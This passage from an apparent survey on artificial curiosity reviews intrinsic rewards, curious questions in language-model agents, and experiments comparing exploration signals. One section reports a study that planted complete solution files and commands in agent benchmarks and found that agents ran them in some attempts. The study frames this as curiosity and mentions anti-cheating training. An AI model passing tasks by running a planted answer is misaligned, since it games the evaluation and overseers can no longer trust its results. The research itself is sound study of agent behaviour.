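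The agent also has no question, because it holds no beliefs that could change when it reaches a target. Nothing in the program distinguishes finding an answer from arriving at a square. The experiment shows that an agent can keep its pursuit of a temporary target separate from its lasting preferences, and can learn to return to the place where targets appear. It doesn't test whether such an agent learns more about its world than one with an intrinsic reward. Ady and colleagues considered that comparison inappropriate on this grid, where repeated visits have no benefit and the targets don't lie at the edge of unexplored territory. The case against intrinsic reward still depends on argument rather than experimental evidence. According to the thesis, success "at curiosity" has no obvious measure, so an experiment to decide the matter would first need one.

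### Targets the agent sets itself

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a way for an agent to choose its own goals. The agent picks a situation g as its goal and gets a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. It also has an estimate, V̂, of the return it will get by pursuing that goal. As it acts, it compares how things are going with what it expected:

δ = reward + γV̂(next situation) − V̂(current situation)

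This prediction error is about reward, unlike the errors of a world model. It is positive when things go better than expected. Gershman proposes that the agent choose the goal with the largest expected sum of these errors, discounted over time. If V̂ stays fixed in the meantime, most of the terms cancel and leave

expected prediction error = V − V̂

where V is the return the agent will really get. The agent is therefore drawn to goals at which it will do better than it now expects.

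Suppose a goal is five steps away and the task ends there, so that V is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the agent expects only 0.10, the goal scores 0.49. Once the agent has learned the route and expects 0.59, the score is zero and it moves on. Gershman calls this quenching, and it has the same effect as cessation when satisfied, without a separate rule for deleting the target. A goal the agent can't reach has a V of zero, so its score is never positive. The method should also handle a noisy TV. If the goal is to see one particular picture out of 10,000, V is only about 0.001, so the goal can't score much above zero.

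An agent can't improve its score by finding everything rewarding, because its expectations would rise too and the errors would vanish. But it has to predict which goals will turn out better than it expects, which requires information that its own estimate V̂ lacks. Learning progress has a similar problem with places the agent has never tried. Gershman says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm, and that future experiments will have to show whether it can handle a very large number of goals.

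The agent's goals are also situations rather than questions. It could decide to get into a locked library, but not to find out who wrote an unsigned letter, unless someone had defined "knowing who wrote the letter" as a situation it could recognise. It also seeks only good surprises. Gershman regards this as realistic, because people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. But an agent meant to learn about the world should sometimes look for disappointing answers.

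An agent could get its questions from other sources, such as a language model or unfilled loops in a network of ideas. It would still have to predict which observation would answer each question, find a way to make that observation, and recognise the answer.

### Information or knowledge

How an agent recognises an answer depends on what curiosity is meant to achieve. Nagel (2023), a philosopher, argues in *Natural curiosity* that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, not for information. White noise on a TV is full of information in the technical sense, but it is boring because there is nothing about it to know. For Nagel, knowledge is a state of mind that a person can be in only if what they believe is true.

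Nagel argues that animals can be curious in this sense without having any concept of knowledge, because they respond to surprise, and surprising events are the ones that teach them something. They pursue knowledge by following surprise, much as they find food that gives them energy by following a sweet taste.

Nagel's claim depends on a narrow meaning of surprise, in which white noise is unsurprising because the viewer has no particular expectations for it to violate. But by the usual measure, negative log probability, white noise is as surprising as a screen can be. A program based on Nagel's account would need a signal that measures something closer to a change in the agent's beliefs.

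An experiment that Nagel discusses illustrates the difference. Hsee and Ruan (2016) left people in a room for four minutes with pens that might give a mild electric shock when clicked. Pens with red stickers always gave a shock, those with green stickers never did, and those with yellow stickers could do either. People clicked an average of 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green and 1.0 red. Nagel remarks that curious people aren't constantly tempted to flip coins. A coin and a yellow pen can be equally unpredictable, but clicking the pen reveals whether its battery is live, which is a lasting fact about the pen.

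The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues instead that curiosity is directed at a question. On his view, a lost bee has an attitude towards the question of where the hive is, which makes it search until something settles the question. This is close to what Ady and colleagues want from a machine, and it doesn't require the bee to represent its own knowledge. Nagel objects that Carruthers is unclear about whether curiosity ends with knowing the answer or merely with believing one. If any belief is enough, a false answer ends curiosity just as well as a true one, and it becomes harder to see why curiosity would have evolved.

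Nagel also doubts that every episode of curiosity has to start with an unexpected event, though Carruthers thinks nearly all of them do. Curiosity about what is in a sealed envelope grows between the first day and the third, even though the envelope looks the same.

When an agent stops looking depends on whether its curiosity aims at belief or knowledge. The agent can't directly check whether its beliefs are true, and the entropy of those beliefs falls to zero when the agent becomes certain, even if it is certain of something false. Inan's condition for satisfying curiosity also depends on belief, since curiosity ends when a person has an experience that they believe is enough to identify the object. A designer who wants the agent to end up with knowledge therefore has to make its beliefs reliable before it stops looking.

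Suppose the agent has two equally likely explanations for the splash, and a witness who is right 90% of the time supports one of them. The agent is now 90% confident in that explanation, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty left. If a second, equally reliable witness independently agrees, the agent's confidence rises to 99% and its uncertainty falls to about 0.1 bits. More agreeing witnesses would reduce the uncertainty further but never to zero, so the designer has to decide how little uncertainty is low enough for the agent to treat the question as answered. As Ady and colleagues point out, people vary this level, because sometimes they need to be right and sometimes a working theory is enough.

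## Curiosity in language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Unlike the grid agent of Ady and colleagues, it can write a question, such as "How did the dark fluid end up on the wall?" It can therefore describe something unknown to it, which Inan's inostensible concepts require. A language-model agent lets such a model act, usually by writing commands that other software carries out, and adds the results to the model's input.

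But a program can write a question without any tendency to look for the answer.

### The questions models ask

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, used a language model to sort the questions in four public collections of conversations. Three record people talking to language models, while in the fourth, OASST1, people also wrote the assistant's side. They counted a question as curious if it was meant to find missing knowledge, causes, further possibilities, another person's view, the effect of an imagined change, or the user's own assumptions. "What problem does it solve?" qualified, but "What format should I use?" did not, because it only helps the assistant finish the task. The model agreed with human annotators on whether a question was curious in 92% of a sample.

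Between 17% and 28% of the questions qualified, depending on the collection. Many of the others asked for task details or kept the conversation going, as in "Would you like me to continue?"

These figures describe the questions' purpose in a conversation. Borah and colleagues make no claim about the model's internal state, and some of their categories concern gaps in someone else's knowledge. For example, "What assumptions are you making?" may show the user a gap, but the reply may not be useful to the model. The conversations also come from older models.

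Users' replies were more often curious after a curious question than after a comparable ordinary one, by about 10 to 14 percentage points in the three collections with real models. This may be because users who are already interested prompt curious questions. In a separate analysis that followed conversations for five replies, users were less curious than the comparison group in the first three replies.

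In a further study, 50 people gave 230 judgments, each comparing a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question. They mostly preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the curious question as the one that would keep them thinking. By consensus, 18 of the 93 curious questions were useful, 39 were not, and the rest were unclear.

### Five commitments

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent needs beyond the ability to produce questions. Their argument extends the early work of Schmidhuber, a co-author, to language models.

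A trained language model's weights don't change while it is in use, so it remains the same function from input text to next-token probabilities. Designers use the word "exploration" for several techniques, such as raising the temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more common), generating many answers and keeping the best, searching a tree of partial answers, or retrieving documents. These techniques change how the agent samples from the function or what text goes into it. Acting in an environment brings in new observations, but they too only become input. Amayuelas and colleagues call all this interaction-level exploration and contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which the agent's predictor changes so that it predicts the environment better as the task goes on.

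Historically, research on artificial curiosity has rewarded agents for improving their predictions and used that reward to guide their actions. Current language-model agents mostly lack this loop. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that these agents "explore stochastically" and that researchers should reserve the word "curiosity" for systems with the loop. They divide the loop into four commitments and add a fifth for agents that choose their own subject.

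| Commitment | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the task because of what it observes | Its error on new cases falls more than that of an agent without the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for the improvement it expects from them | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, but not once the intrinsic signal is removed |
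| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left its input | Its accuracy survives clearing the input, but not clearing its stored state as well |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what to predict | None proposed |

Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate the difference between stochastic exploration and curiosity with an agent that studies a new material. A stochastic agent generates varied hypotheses, tests them in any order, and adds the failures to its input. A curious agent predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the experiment that best distinguishes the hypotheses, and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

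By this standard, many well-known systems implement only part of the loop. Reflexion stores notes on its failures and Voyager stores programs for skills it has learned, but neither chooses actions for what it would learn from them. The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve run long investigations, but people set the problem and the measure of success.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept prediction error as one measure of expected improvement, but an agent that follows it would soon prefer the fair lever to the one it can learn about, and so fail their test for acting to learn. The standard's commitments also describe a general desire to learn. None requires an agent to want one particular answer, or to stop looking once it has found it.

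### Does reading count as learning?

The main objection Amayuelas and colleagues consider concerns in-context learning. A model's predictions about an environment often become more accurate as its input fills with observations from that environment. Some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model infers which of many situations from its training it is in. If so, the agent is already updating its predictions.

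The lever example supports this objection. The agent's rule for predicting heads, (h + 1)/(n + 2), stays the same while the counts of heads (h) and pulls (n) change. The rule is a fixed function of the agent's history, just as a language model is a fixed function of its input, yet an agent that uses the rule clearly learns about the lever. So an agent may be learning even if its model's weights stay the same.

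Amayuelas and colleagues largely concede the point, calling in-context learning a boundary case that can meet the first two commitments. Their argument then depends on the other two commitments. Better predictions alone don't make an agent choose informative actions, and the agent loses what it has learned when the observations no longer fit in its input.

An agent could get around its input limit by writing conclusions to a file and reading them later. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a system with such a memory could meet the commitments, though they suspect that lasting learning on a large scale will require changing the weights. They also say that different prompting can't make in-context learning meet the last two commitments. This claim is hard to reconcile with their framework, which allows the predictor to consist of written hypotheses and further calls to the same model. A designer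 could prompt a model to carry out each step of the materials example and save the results, though the model might not perform the steps well.

Elmoznino and colleagues come close to the third commitment by training a separate policy to seek learning progress in a fixed in-context learner. However, they also prove that an exact reward of this kind is impossible when actions change the agent's situation.

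Another objection is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that this usually happens before people use the model, so it can't help the agent decide what to look at next during a task. They also address the objection that agents with tools already interact with the world. They argue that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, and cite an experiment in which agents came across useful information but didn't use it.

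### Ignoring an answer in plain sight

For that experiment, reported in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would find them. They used tasks from Terminal-Bench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported problems in real software) and AppWorld (everyday jobs, such as managing email, in simulated apps). In the first two, they placed a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command that, according to its help text, "returns the complete solution to this task".

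They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning that they had trained further, with ten attempts at each task. They recorded how often the solution appeared in the agent's input and how often the agent then opened, ran or called it. The ranges in the table cover the three models, and the last two columns give gpt-oss-120b's success rate.

| Tasks | Attempts that saw the solution | Attempts that used it | Success without it | Success with it |
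|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of attempts and called the command in 0.5%.

To check whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. The agents typically carried on without mentioning it. They were able to understand the solution, because they used it and succeeded much more often when it was in the user's prompt instead. Training against cheating could still be part of the reason they ignored it, since a model might learn to pass over such files without saying why.

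On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often when it reasoned more, in 37% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting compared with 11% at its lowest. Giving agents a special tool for editing files raised their success rate but made them less likely to investigate a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool fall back on habits from training and start editing before looking around. Prompts that told agents to investigate every file they found worked best, and the most effective one also gave the highest score on the original Terminal-Bench.

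A model trained only on AppWorld used the planted command less often than one trained on a broader mix of tasks. It solved more AppWorld tasks in a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but fewer with ten attempts (65.8% against 69.0%). Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to unexpected information, and none worked.

The paper calls the missing ability environmental curiosity. But the solution would have helped with the task, so even an agent that cared only about task reward had a reason to open it. The experiment therefore shows that the agents failed to notice something worth investigating, which an intrinsic reward might or might not correct. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may behave differently.

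### Uncertainty about the model's own words

An intrinsic reward can also shape a model during training. *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration; Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds one to the training of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The model attempts mathematics problems, and a program checks its final answers. Models trained this way often settle too early on a few ways of answering.

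Dai and colleagues first tried counting how often similar reasoning came up. They turned each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells, and counted the lists in each cell. Most of the reasoning ended up in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts couldn't be used to distinguish familiar reasoning from new.

They then based a bonus on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model found the words it had just written. For an answer o of T tokens to a question q, the bonus is

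B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, q)

where π is the probability the model gave to each token. This is the model's average surprise at its own answer. The total reward is

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward from the checker, α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that falls during training.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with ω = 1, κ = 4 and α = 0.5. If the model gave each token of its answer a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11 and the bonus is 0.05. If it gave each token a probability of 0.5, B is 0.69 and the bonus reaches its limit of 0.25. The total reward for a correct answer is therefore 1.05 if the model was confident and 1.25 if it was less confident, while the total for a wrong answer is −0.95 or −0.75. Training thus favours unfamiliar correct answers and discourages confident mistakes. Dai and colleagues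 prove this in general form.

The other bonus comes from the critic, a part of some training systems that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will get. Dai and colleagues give the critic several output heads, train each on a different sample of the data, and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. They prove that this standard deviation estimates a count-based bonus under a simplifying assumption about the environment. It also fell during training.

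The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four sets of competition-style problems. GRPO and PPO are standard training methods, and only PPO has a critic.

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
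| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with 16 critic heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

The gains are consistent but small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 percentage points is less than one extra problem. Both methods learned more slowly than the standard ones at first. With a constant weight on the perplexity bonus, the average was 48.2, the same as with no bonus.

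Amayuelas and colleagues object that perplexity measures uncertainty about the model's output rather than about the world. Dai and colleagues describe it as the model's "uncertainty about its own actions". The objection is sound for this bonus. A model that knows a proof but could begin it with any of ten equally likely words has a surprise of log 10, or 2.3 nats, at the first word, and learns nothing from the choice. The model's own random sampling can therefore act as a noisy TV, and only the limit on the bonus, its declining weight and the checker restrain this effect.

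The objection is weaker for the critic, which Amayuelas and colleagues don't discuss. Its heads predict whether the checker, which is part of the environment, will accept an answer. Disagreement among the heads is thus a sign of something the model could learn, though only about right and wrong answers and only during training. Although disagreement is closer than perplexity to curiosity in the traditional sense, it had no clear advantage: it raised the average by 2.1 points, and perplexity raised it by 2.4.

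Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. The perplexity bonus preserved the difference, which could help a curious agent. An agent that is equally confident whether it is right or wrong can't use its confidence to find gaps in its knowledge.

### Looking things up when predictions fail

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, use uncertainty to decide when an agent should consult outside sources. Their agent operates Android apps by tapping, typing and swiping. The method works as follows:

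1. Before an action, the model predicts a description of the next screen. Afterwards, it describes the screen that appeared.
2. The system averages the token probabilities across each description, which gives a predicted distribution P and an observed distribution Q.
3. It measures how far apart they are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q. It then adds a small amount for the probability of tokens outside the most likely few.
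4. It adds up these scores for each app, giving each step a weight. When the total passes a threshold, it searches documentation, source code and records of earlier attempts.
5. It condenses the results into an AppCard, a short guide to what the app does, which buttons do what, and what commonly goes wrong. The agent reads the card when it uses the app.

The divergence is 0 bits for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. If the model gives "gallery" a probability of 90% and "camera" 10% before the action, and the reverse afterwards, the score is 0.53 bits.

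Li and colleagues call this score information gain, but it compares two descriptions of a screen without accounting for the agent's beliefs about how the app works. A news app with unpredictable headlines would score highly even if the agent knew what every button did. The scores are also never negative, so an app's total can't fall, and long use may trigger a search whether or not the agent needs one.

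On the 116 tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark, AppCards raised the success rate from 84.5% to 88.8% with GPT-5 and from 65.5% to 71.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the rate fell from 61.2% to 60.3% with Grok 4 Fast. Four of the five extra tasks GPT-5 completed were among the 19 hardest, whereas Grok 4 Fast completed four fewer of those with AppCards than without. Because these comparisons are only between agents with and without AppCards, they don't show whether using the curiosity score to decide when to search works better than a fixed rule, such as making a card for every app in advance.

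### Experiments that test written hypotheses

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs experiments to improve its predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues cite it as an example of the first four commitments. The system has three parts. The Statistician is a language model that estimates the probability of each outcome, given the situation, the action and a set of hypotheses written in ordinary language. The Scientist, another copy of the model, proposes revised hypotheses from recent observations. The Experimenter collects those observations.

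The system scores a set of hypotheses by the total log probability that the Statistician assigns to recent observations when the hypotheses are in its prompt. It always accepts a revision that raises the score. If a revision lowers the score by d, the system accepts it with probability e⁻ᵈ, or 37% when d is 1, which helps the search leave a poor set.

Levy and colleagues tested the system in a text game without task rewards. In the game, water makes a seed grow into a plant, a small herbivore needs one grown plant to grow, and a large herbivore needs two. The researchers compared several ways of choosing experiments. The table shows how much the predictions improved over training, where 0 means no better than having no hypotheses and 1 means perfect from the start.

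| How the Experimenter chose | Plant | Small herbivore | Large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, to match the final test | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Surprise | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress within six types of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| At random | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Learning progress on single events | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Learning progress on single events was too noisy, and the agent spent most of its time moving onto objects. Averaging progress within types of event helped, but the designers had to supply the types, and results varied so much between runs that the lead over random choice is uncertain. Surprise had an advantage in this game because the most complicated events also had the longest descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. Levy and colleagues don't expect that advantage in more complex worlds.

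The written hypotheses were less useful than ordinary training. When Levy and colleagues trained the Statistician's weights on the surprise-seeking agent's observations, its top three predictions always included the correct outcome. With the same agent's hypotheses instead, they included it for 74% of plant growth events, 2% of small-herbivore events and 29% of large-herbivore events. The researchers had hoped that written hypotheses would carry over better to a reworded version of the game, but the figures with hypotheses fell to zero for all three kinds of event, compared with 7%, 21% and 67% for the trained model. Many of the hypotheses had repeated examples in the game's original wording. Both language models were small, and a more capable Scientist might write more general rules.

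The system can state its hypotheses in language, but that language doesn't directly affect what it tries. The Experimenter is a small network that can't read the hypotheses and receives only a reward based on the Statistician's predictions. It therefore can't identify what a hypothesis leaves out and design a test for it.

### Choosing goals by expected progress

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's knowledge of meaning to estimate learning progress, here the change in an agent's chance of achieving a goal. The usual methods either keep a separate record for each goal, which takes too many attempts when there are thousands of goals, or depend on an expert to group similar goals.

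MAGELLAN passes the text of a goal g through a language model and trains it, with a small added network, to predict the agent's probability of success, C(g), from recent attempts. It also keeps older versions of this predictor. Estimated progress is the absolute difference

|C now(g) − C earlier(g)|

and the agent mostly picks goals in proportion to it. At first all its choices are random, and later 20% are. If practice raises the estimate for "grow lion" from 0.2 to 0.5, the goal scores 0.3. Estimates for similar goals change too, even if the agent has never attempted them. The method therefore gives some guidance about untried goals, which ordinary measures of learning progress can't do.

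Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a text game with 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible because a necessary object was missing. Only about 25 goals involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. Within 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings to reach 90% success in every category of possible goal. A method with expert groupings learned faster because an expert had put all the impossible goals in one group, making them easy to avoid. On goals the agent had not practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of success were off by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for separate records and 0.09 for expert groupings.

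MAGELLAN's advantage depends on the agent already improving on some goals. When the agent had stopped improving on every goal and the team replaced the goals with new ones, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and an agent using expert groupings of goals found the next learnable ones sooner. MAGELLAN's agent also selects its goals from a list that people wrote, and these goals, like IMAGINE's, aren't questions.

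Amayuelas and colleagues think AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions. The system records a language model's degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the size of the change to guide its search for further hypotheses. People supply the data but no research goal. The results stay in the search record, and the model itself doesn't change.

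## Do curious agents learn more about their world?

Experiments on curious agents don't all measure the same kind of learning. The maze results for Learning Progress Monitoring counted the states an agent had visited, for example, while Bhaskara and Wang compared agents by the errors of their world models. Gruaz and colleagues separate three measures, each taken after a fixed number of steps:

- Discovery is the share of the world's states that the agent has not yet visited.
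- Model accuracy is the difference between the agent's estimates of where each action leads and the true probabilities.
- Even coverage is the difference between the agent's visits and an equal share for every state.

Lower numbers are better for all three. The third matters in a world that can change, because an agent that explores everything and then stays in one corner will miss anything new that appears elsewhere. That agent would still have a perfect discovery score, and may have a good model.

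### Two agents in four rooms

Suppose a world has four rooms, A to D, with two doors each. The left doors lead from A to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. Every right door leads to A. Two agents start in A and take 12 steps. One always uses the left door, while the other uses the right door on its first visit to a room and the left door on later visits.

Both agents estimate where each door leads with the rule that Gruaz and colleagues use:

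estimated chance = (times the door led to that room + 1/N) / (times the agent tried the door + 1)

Here N is the number of rooms. For an untried door, the agent gives each room a 25% chance. After one try, it gives a 62.5% chance to the room it reached.

| Measure | Left doors only | Right door first |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to find all four rooms | 3 | 9 |
| Error of the model after 12 steps | 0.32 | 0.23 |
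| Unevenness of visits after 12 steps | 0 | 0.10 |

The last two rows are root mean squared errors. The first agent finds the rooms sooner and visits them equally often, but it has learned nothing about the right doors. The second has tried seven of the eight doors and has the better model.

An agent that visits rooms unevenly takes longer, on average across the rooms, to return to each one. In the long run, the average time between visits to a room is 1 divided by the share of time the agent spends there. The second agent entered room D once in 12 steps, so at that rate it would return every 12 steps. Its average over the four rooms would be 5.5 steps, compared with 4 for the first agent. Gruaz and colleagues prove that even coverage always gives the shortest average.

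### Six rewards in generated worlds

Gruaz and colleagues compared intrinsic rewards by building agents that were otherwise alike. Each agent remembers every result perfectly, estimates the world's rules as above, and plans with those estimates. It usually takes the action it expects to bring the most intrinsic reward. Any consistent difference between two agents in the same worlds must therefore come from their rewards or from how the researchers tuned each agent to its reward.

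Three of the rewards were novelty, surprise and information gain, with information gain measured simply as how far a result moves the agent's prediction. The other three were:

- Empowerment, which rewards the agent for reaching states where its actions have many different and predictable results. A room with four doors that the agent knows lead to four different places is worth 2 bits.
- The maximum occupancy principle, which adds to surprise a bonus for varying one's own actions.
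- Successor-predecessor exploration, which rewards the agent for reaching a state that is hard to reach from anywhere except where it is now.

A program generated the worlds by laying out a branching maze and turning some points into rooms. Most worlds had 100 states, with 16 in each of four rooms and 36 in the corridors. The team ran every agent for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each type.

| Type of world | What is special about it | Effect on the results |
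|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | Novelty, surprise and information gain are about equally good at discovery |
| Sink | 50 extra one-way connections lead into one room | Novelty is best at discovery, and differences in even coverage grow |
| Source | 50 extra one-way connections lead out of one room | Surprise and information gain give better models than novelty |
| Stochastic | In one room, actions lead to a random neighbour | Surprise and maximum occupancy give very uneven coverage |
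| Mixed | One room of each kind | Surprise and information gain have an advantage in model accuracy |

Novelty produced the most even coverage in all five types. Empowerment did badly throughout, because an untried action seems equally likely to lead anywhere and so appears to give the agent no control. The agent therefore stayed in places it already knew. Researchers designed empowerment for agents that know how their world works, so this is a poor test of its intended use.

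The team then varied the amount of branching, the number of rooms and the room size to create 135 more classes of world, with 100 examples of each. On average, agents driven by information gain discovered the most and built the most accurate models, while agents driven by novelty covered their worlds most evenly.

### Why sinks and branches reverse the ranking

The averages don't show the reversals, which the four rooms help to explain. Room A is a sink, since every right door leads there. The agent that tests right doors has to walk back each time, and the walk gets longer as the agent explores farther from A. With 100 rooms in a row instead of four, it would need 5,049 steps to find them all, while the agent that uses only left doors would need 99. But if the right doors led to unexplored branches of the maze, the left-door agent would miss them.

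Novelty doesn't depend on which actions an agent has tried, so an agent that seeks novelty may return to a rarely visited state instead of trying a new action where it is. An agent that seeks information gain has a reason to try the new action, even in a familiar state.

Gruaz and colleagues tested both effects in worlds with a small sink room and 96 other states. Novelty and successor-predecessor exploration did best when those states formed a straight line, but were among the worst at discovery and model accuracy when they formed a tree. Adding connections to the sink in the straight-line worlds generally improved the performance of these two rewards relative to the others.

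This also limits what researchers can conclude about people. *Novelty is not surprise* found that novelty best explained how people explored, but its experiment used a world much like the straight line with a sink. Gruaz and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment in a branching world, where seeking novelty is a worse strategy.

### Combining novelty and information gain

Since one or the other of these two rewards was usually best, the team tried adding them together:

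reward = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5, the agents did almost as well as those using the best single reward, on all three measures and in every class of world. They did about as well with α at 0.75, and some mixtures did better than any single reward.

A likely reason is that the balance between the two rewards changes by itself. Information gain fades to zero as the agent learns, and an agent that seeks nothing else ends up acting at random. Novelty doesn't fade in the same way, because a state the agent has visited half as often as another earns a novelty reward about 0.69 nats higher, however long the agent has been exploring. An agent that seeks both therefore tests actions early on and keeps visiting less-visited states later.

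Two details of the method make the result look stronger than it is. The scores run from 0 for the best single reward to 1 for the worst, so one very bad reward makes all the good ones look close together. The team also tuned each agent's randomness separately for every combination of reward, measure and class of world, so the mixture that did well on discovery may have used a different setting from the one that did well on even coverage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single agent can do well on all three measures at once.

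### When a task reward appears

To test whether the three measures relate to anything else an agent might need, Gruaz and colleagues hid a task reward in the same kinds of world, in three ways. In the first, the reward was there from the start, and the agent had to come across it. In the second, it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location, so the agent needed a good model to plan a route. In the third, it appeared unannounced after 2,000 steps, and the agent went on exploring.

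Information gain did best in the first two cases and novelty in the third. This matches the results for discovery, model accuracy and evenness of coverage. A mixture with α = 0.75 was close to the best in all three cases. The kind of learning a designer should want therefore depends on when the agent will receive its task and what it will know about the task.

In mixed worlds, after 10,000 steps, agents seeking surprise spent much of their time in the stochastic room, while those seeking novelty spread their time almost evenly. Yet along the path of one randomly moving agent, the rewards for surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. Two rewards can be strongly correlated on a given path and still lead agents to behave very differently, because the agents choose their own paths.

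### Curiosity Bandits

The worlds in these simulations have fixed rules, and the agents learn those rules about as well as possible. Ady compared agents in a similar way but used a less capable learner. Ady's thesis proposes Curiosity Bandits, worlds with a single state and a few actions, in which the researcher keeps the learner the same and changes only the curiosity signal.

In the first of these, one action always returned 0, another returned a random number between −1 and 1, and a third followed a slow wave that repeated about every 6,300 steps. A curious agent should presumably prefer the wave, which is neither trivial nor impossible to predict. An agent rewarded for the size of its prediction errors preferred the random numbers. An agent rewarded only when results were better than it predicted favoured the wave near its peaks and the constant action near its troughs. This pattern arose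 partly because the learner's estimate for each action also included the value of what it might do next. The study recorded which actions the agents chose but did not measure how much they learned.

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, added that measurement. In their main test, each of four actions returned a number from a different source. One source was constant, two were noisy around a fixed average, and one drifted. A separate predictor for each source learned its average with the rule

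new estimate = old estimate + α × (observed number − old estimate)

where α is now the predictor's step size. An ideal agent would sample all four, lose interest in the constant source and then in the noisy ones, and spend most of its time on the drifting one, where there is always more to learn.

The team tried 14 intrinsic rewards with more than 50,000 combinations of settings and ran each combination 200 times. One of the simplest rewards was weight change, the distance the estimate moves after each observation. It is closely related to information gain, which for a bell-curve belief of fixed width grows with the square of that distance, as in VIME. But with a fixed step size, the noisy sources distracted the agent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the step size α stays at 0.1, the estimate keeps moving by about 0.08 per observation even when the agent has nothing left to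 learn.

Linke and colleagues then let each predictor adjust its own step size, α. The method raises α when successive errors have the same sign, which suggests that the estimate is lagging behind, and lowers it when the sign keeps changing, which suggests noise. If α falls to 0.001, the noisy source yields a reward of only about 0.0008 per observation. The predictor for the drifting source keeps a large step size, so that source continues to yield reward.

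This change roughly halved the prediction error overall. Rewarding weight change now gave the lowest error, 0.108, and rewarding squared prediction error gave the highest, 0.292. Rewarding the absolute change in recent error, a form of learning progress, gave an error of 0.124 and left the agent choosing almost evenly among the four actions. Learning progress is a poor guide here because a predictor that follows a drifting source well has a steady error, so it appears to make no progress even though it is constantly learning.

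A harder test had eight sources, including one whose values jumped suddenly. Rewarding the agent for weight change worked better than choosing sources evenly. Rewarding it for Bayesian surprise, here a rough estimate of information gain, worked worse than choosing evenly because the agent spent nearly all its time on the jumping source. The estimate assumed that the numbers followed a bell curve, which was wrong for that source. In the four-source test, a second method of choosing actions gave similar results, so those findings don't depend on one algorithm. They suggest that a designer can sometimes deal with a noisy TV by improving the learner instead of the reward.

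### World models that learn from images

Researchers can find out what causes a difference in simple worlds because they know the true rules and can change one thing at a time. But these experiments can't show whether the same ranking holds for large neural networks that learn from images. In a world of 100 labelled states, an agent can always use the labels to check whether it has been somewhere before, while an agent with a camera has to learn features for recognising whether two views show the same place. Both its estimates of novelty and its prediction errors depend on those features.

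In their comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, Keller and colleagues used DreamerV3, a large world model of this kind. The agents first explored without seeking task reward. The team then trained a new controller for each task on the world model's predictions, and judged the model by how well the controller performed. This is a fourth measure of learning, how useful the model is for control. It can differ from accuracy if the model predicts well only in situations that don't come up in the task.

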